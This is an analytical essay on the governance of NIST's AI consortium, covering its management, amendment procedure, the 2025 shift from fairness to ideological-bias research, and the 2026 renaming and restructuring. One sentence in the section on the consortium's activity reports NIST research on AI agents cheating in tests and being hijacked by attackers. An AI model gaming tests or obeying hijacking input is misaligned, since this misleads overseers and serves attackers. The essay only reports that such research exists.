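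The first managers were Kathleen Roberts and Jacob Taylor, who was also NIST's senior advisor for critical and emerging technologies. When NIST called for members in 2023, Taylor said the institute should be "highly interactive because the technology is emerging so quickly". Central control suits that aim because a manager can move a group onto a new kind of model without waiting for 280 organisations to agree.

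However, members are unpaid. NIST can assign a company to a group, but it can't make the company send its best engineer or give her time to prepare. If a manager regularly ignored members' preferences, many of those assigned to a group would probably not attend its meetings.

### The institute's leaders and the first plenary

When the consortium launched in February 2024, NIST (2024) called it a "critical pillar" of the institute that would connect the institute's research and testing with AI safety work elsewhere. The day before, the government had named Elizabeth Kelly the institute's chief executive and Elham Tabassi its chief technology officer. The agreement gave the Consortium Manager the final say, but Kelly led the institute whose research the members were there to support.

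The consortium began with five working groups:

- risk management for generative AI
- synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video made by AI
- evaluations of AI systems
- red teaming
- the safety and security of models

Members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* dates the meeting to 7 December, a Saturday. Werner (2024), in *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, gives Tuesday 3 December, which seems more likely for a working meeting.

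According to NIST, members presented work on three subjects. The first was a template for organisations to report voluntarily on how they manage the risks of generative AI. The second was how to evaluate whether large general-purpose models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. That work covered what a model can do, how an attacker might use it, and how to design the tests. The third was safeguards against deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as a service.

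Borhane Blili-Hamelin, a consultant at the AI auditing firm BABL AI, came away "hopeful". Werner quotes him in the company's account praising the consortium as "a persistent space for outside organizations to collaborate". The post suggests why a small firm would pay to join, since few have regular access to NIST's scientists. But because the company was writing about its own consultant, the post is not independent evidence that the work was good.

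NIST had published a summary of the consortium's plenary, so FedScoop's report that it had published no records of the consortium's meetings was slightly too strong. But the summary lists the subjects of the presentations and hardly any findings, so an outsider could not use the reporting template or repeat the chemical and biological evaluations from it.

The plenary was also meant to set research priorities for 2025. NIST expected to open a new application process that year but didn't open it until May 2026.

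### How NIST changes the agreement

Under article 6.1 of the 2023 agreement, NIST can propose an amendment, which must be identical for every member. If a member does not sign in time, NIST may end that member's agreement.

A member can also leave at any time by giving 30 days' notice, and NIST can end a member's agreement on the same notice without first offering an amendment. The threat of termination in article 6.1 therefore adds little to NIST's power. The requirement to offer every member the same change matters more, because it stops NIST from using this procedure to quietly give a large AI developer better terms than a university.

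It also makes negotiation difficult. If Larkfield's lawyers object to one sentence, NIST would have to offer any new wording to every member, and with more than 280 members it has good reason to refuse. Members could force a change if enough of them declined to sign. But a member that refuses alone loses its place, and it cannot know how many others will refuse.

Leaving also does not undo what a member has already contributed. Larkfield could stop sending staff, but an invention it had put into the public domain would stay there.

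NIST can end an agreement without waiting the 30 days if foreign control of the member changes. If an overseas investor took over Larkfield in the middle of a project, NIST could remove the company from its working group immediately. The certification of foreign ownership that members make on joining shows only who controlled them when they signed, and this power lets NIST act on later changes.

### The revision of March 2025

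Kelly left the institute in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. Later that month, Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that staff at the institute and at NIST's semiconductor programme were bracing for firings, though technical staff seemed likely to be spared for the time being. Fortune (2025) noted that gutting the institute would not fit well with the views of Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, who had praised NIST's scientists and its AI work at his confirmation hearing. Both outlets reported on expected cuts, so their stories do not show how many staff the institute lost.

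In March NIST sent members a revised agreement. Drawing on a WIRED report, Smith (2025) writes in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs.

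The new wording echoed a January 2025 executive order that called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and it appeared in the members' contracts within about two months of the order.

Smith, who directs a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that fairness is a technical question as well as a political one. She and her colleagues gave ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English and compared its replies. For varieties other than standard American and British English, comprehension was 9 per cent lower and demeaning content 25 per cent worse. In a separate study of image generators, 16 per cent of the pictures of financial analysts included women, although women make up 43.9 per cent of US financial analysts.

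These failures are measurable, and a product that serves a customer worse because of her dialect is defective regardless of her politics. What NIST wanted members to measure instead is less clear, because people disagree about which answers are ideologically biased. But research on political bias can also be rigorous. The institute has since tested whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives, and evaluators could adapt that approach to other political positions. Smith's examples make a good case against dropping fairness research, but they don't show that NIST was wrong to add research on political bias.

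Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that NIST has long guarded its reputation for apolitical science, but that tension between science and politics is not new there. NIST was slow to update its website after the revision, and in June 2025 it still described the consortium's purpose there as a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI".

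It is unclear how many members signed the March revision, or whether NIST ended the agreements of any that refused. Smith reports the new instructions but does not mention any resignations.

### A new name and new groups in 2026

When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he also restructured it, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Its new tasks included evaluating American and foreign AI systems and serving as industry's main point of contact for testing. The consortium kept its old name for longer than the institute did.

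The new name first appeared in July 2025, in one of the more than 90 actions that the White House's AI Action Plan recommended to federal agencies. In a March 2026 briefing to its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) quoted the recommendation to "convene the NIST AI Consortium" and develop measurements that would "promote the development of AI". NIST's website already used the new name that month, and the agency formally announced it on 29 May.

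In its May notice, NIST described the change as "mandated" by the Action Plan, although the plan's items were recommendations. It also cited the January 2025 executive order and a 2020 law on national AI research. NIST wrote in the notice that existing members "may be asked" to sign amendments, but in a press release published the same day it said that members "must sign an amendment" to accept the changes.

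Six task groups replaced the five working groups. Standards drafting and documentation templates now have their own groups, but synthetic content and red teaming no longer do. NIST also gave the consortium broader aims, including promoting American AI technology and investing in science that uses AI.

The work changed less than the new name suggests. NIST kept a group on evaluation methods and restarted the one on chemical and biological security. The group that works with the intelligence research agency IARPA has "Bias Effects" in its title and is to look for solutions to misinformation, among other problems, even though the same White House Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework. One likely reason the consortium still covers the subject is that intelligence analysts need language models that do not mislead them.

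When members received their draft amendments that summer, NIST warned them in its FAQs not to sign a draft that named the wrong principal investigator. Other staff changes would have to wait for a separate amendment after the current round, and new staff could not take part until then. Because NIST expected activities to resume in August, a member whose original team had left could have signed the new terms promptly and still had nobody who could attend the first meetings.

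### "Super intelligence"

The White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" in late September 2026. Researchers usually use the term for AI far more capable than humans, but the administration uses it as a new name for AI in general. NIST's main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September. In October, the State Department told its staff to use the term in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but to leave legal language and historical records alone (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*).

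NIST updated the consortium's application page on 20 October and now asks for expertise in subjects such as "Super Intelligence Metrology". The rewording is incomplete, because NIST still calls the group the NIST AI Consortium on the page and still asks applicants on the form what "AI expertise" they would bring.

The new wording on the application page does not by itself change an existing member's contract. NIST would need another amendment under article 6.1 to add "super intelligence" to the agreements, assuming the 2026 amendment kept that article. If NIST follows the State Department's approach to legal language, members may never have to sign such an amendment.

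### Who runs the consortium now

In its July 2026 FAQs, NIST told members to contact the Consortium Manager about staff changes but did not name the manager. Public evidence is also mixed on which part of NIST is in charge.

The best evidence linking the consortium to the institute is the March 2026 briefing, in which NIST still listed "290+ organizations via the AI Consortium CRADA" among the institute's partnerships.

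Much of the planned research, however, resembles the work of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, a separate, older part of the agency. One task group will build tools for the ARIA programme, which the briefing places under the laboratory. Another will draft standards for testing AI systems, and the laboratory's stated goal is to transform such testing. The chemical and biological group is closer to the institute's national security work.

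By November 2026, NIST's page for the institute listed voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators among its tasks, but did not indicate that the institute ran the consortium. The announcement of the new consortium in May quoted Craig Burkhardt, NIST's deputy director, but nobody from the institute.

NIST's central management most likely oversees the consortium now, while the laboratory leads most of the research and the institute contributes to some of it. This is an inference from how NIST divides its projects, and the agency could confirm or correct it by naming the consortium's manager. The arrangement would partly protect the consortium from the institute's troubles, including the lack of a permanent leader that ABC News reported in November.

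### How active the consortium has been

The consortium seems to have done little in 2025. FedScoop described the May 2026 announcement as the first news about the consortium in some time. The March 2026 briefing is better evidence, because NIST was telling its own advisers what it had achieved in AI. NIST reported new research on how AI agents cheat in tests and how attackers can hijack them, but credited no result to the consortium. It mentioned a "re-envisioned" consortium only as something still to come.

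In the May 2026 notice, NIST called the consortium's research activities "ongoing", but two months later it expected them to "resume in earnest" in August. Both could be true if a few groups had kept meeting while most stopped, though NIST would probably not have spoken of resuming the work if it had been going well.

It is uncertain whether work resumed in August. NIST updated the member list and the application page in October, so somebody is still administering the consortium. NIST does not seem to have publicly announced a meeting or a research result since the summer, but that is weak evidence that nothing is happening. It promises the full list of activities, goals and outcomes only to members, so a task group could have met every week since August without any public record.

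### The case for and against central control

NIST needs someone to have the final say, because if every member had to approve each decision, any of them could block a test that made its product look bad. Majority voting would not solve this, since many members are companies with a commercial interest in the results, while a NIST official has no product to sell. Because every member gets the same amendments, a five-person charity has the same contract as Microsoft, on terms it could not have negotiated for itself.

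Some members wanted NIST to have a coordinating role. Craig Lawrence, then interim head of ARLIS, said that joining would help ARLIS coordinate policy and methods "across the federal government". ARLIS is a University of Maryland laboratory that works for the defence and intelligence agencies. Such coordination is easier when one agency can set a common plan. Lawrence and Blili-Hamelin were praising cooperation through NIST, but neither was defending its power to rewrite the agreement.

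That power is harder to defend, because NIST answers to the President and its officials cannot keep a research programme that the administration has rejected. NIST tells applicants that the consortium's activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities". An elected government is entitled to redirect the research it pays for, but consortium members pay for their own part. A university that assigned a fairness researcher to the consortium in 2024 might have found a year later, after paying for her time, that NIST no longer listed her field among the skills it wanted.

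The university could leave on 30 days' notice, so NIST cannot force anyone to work towards aims they reject. But the members most likely to leave over a revision are those that care most about the work it removed, and after they leave, NIST will hear fewer objections to the next revision.

NIST could reduce this problem without giving up central control. It could keep identical legal terms for everyone but let working groups finish projects they started before new priorities took effect. It could also publish each amendment with the changes marked and report how many members declined to sign.
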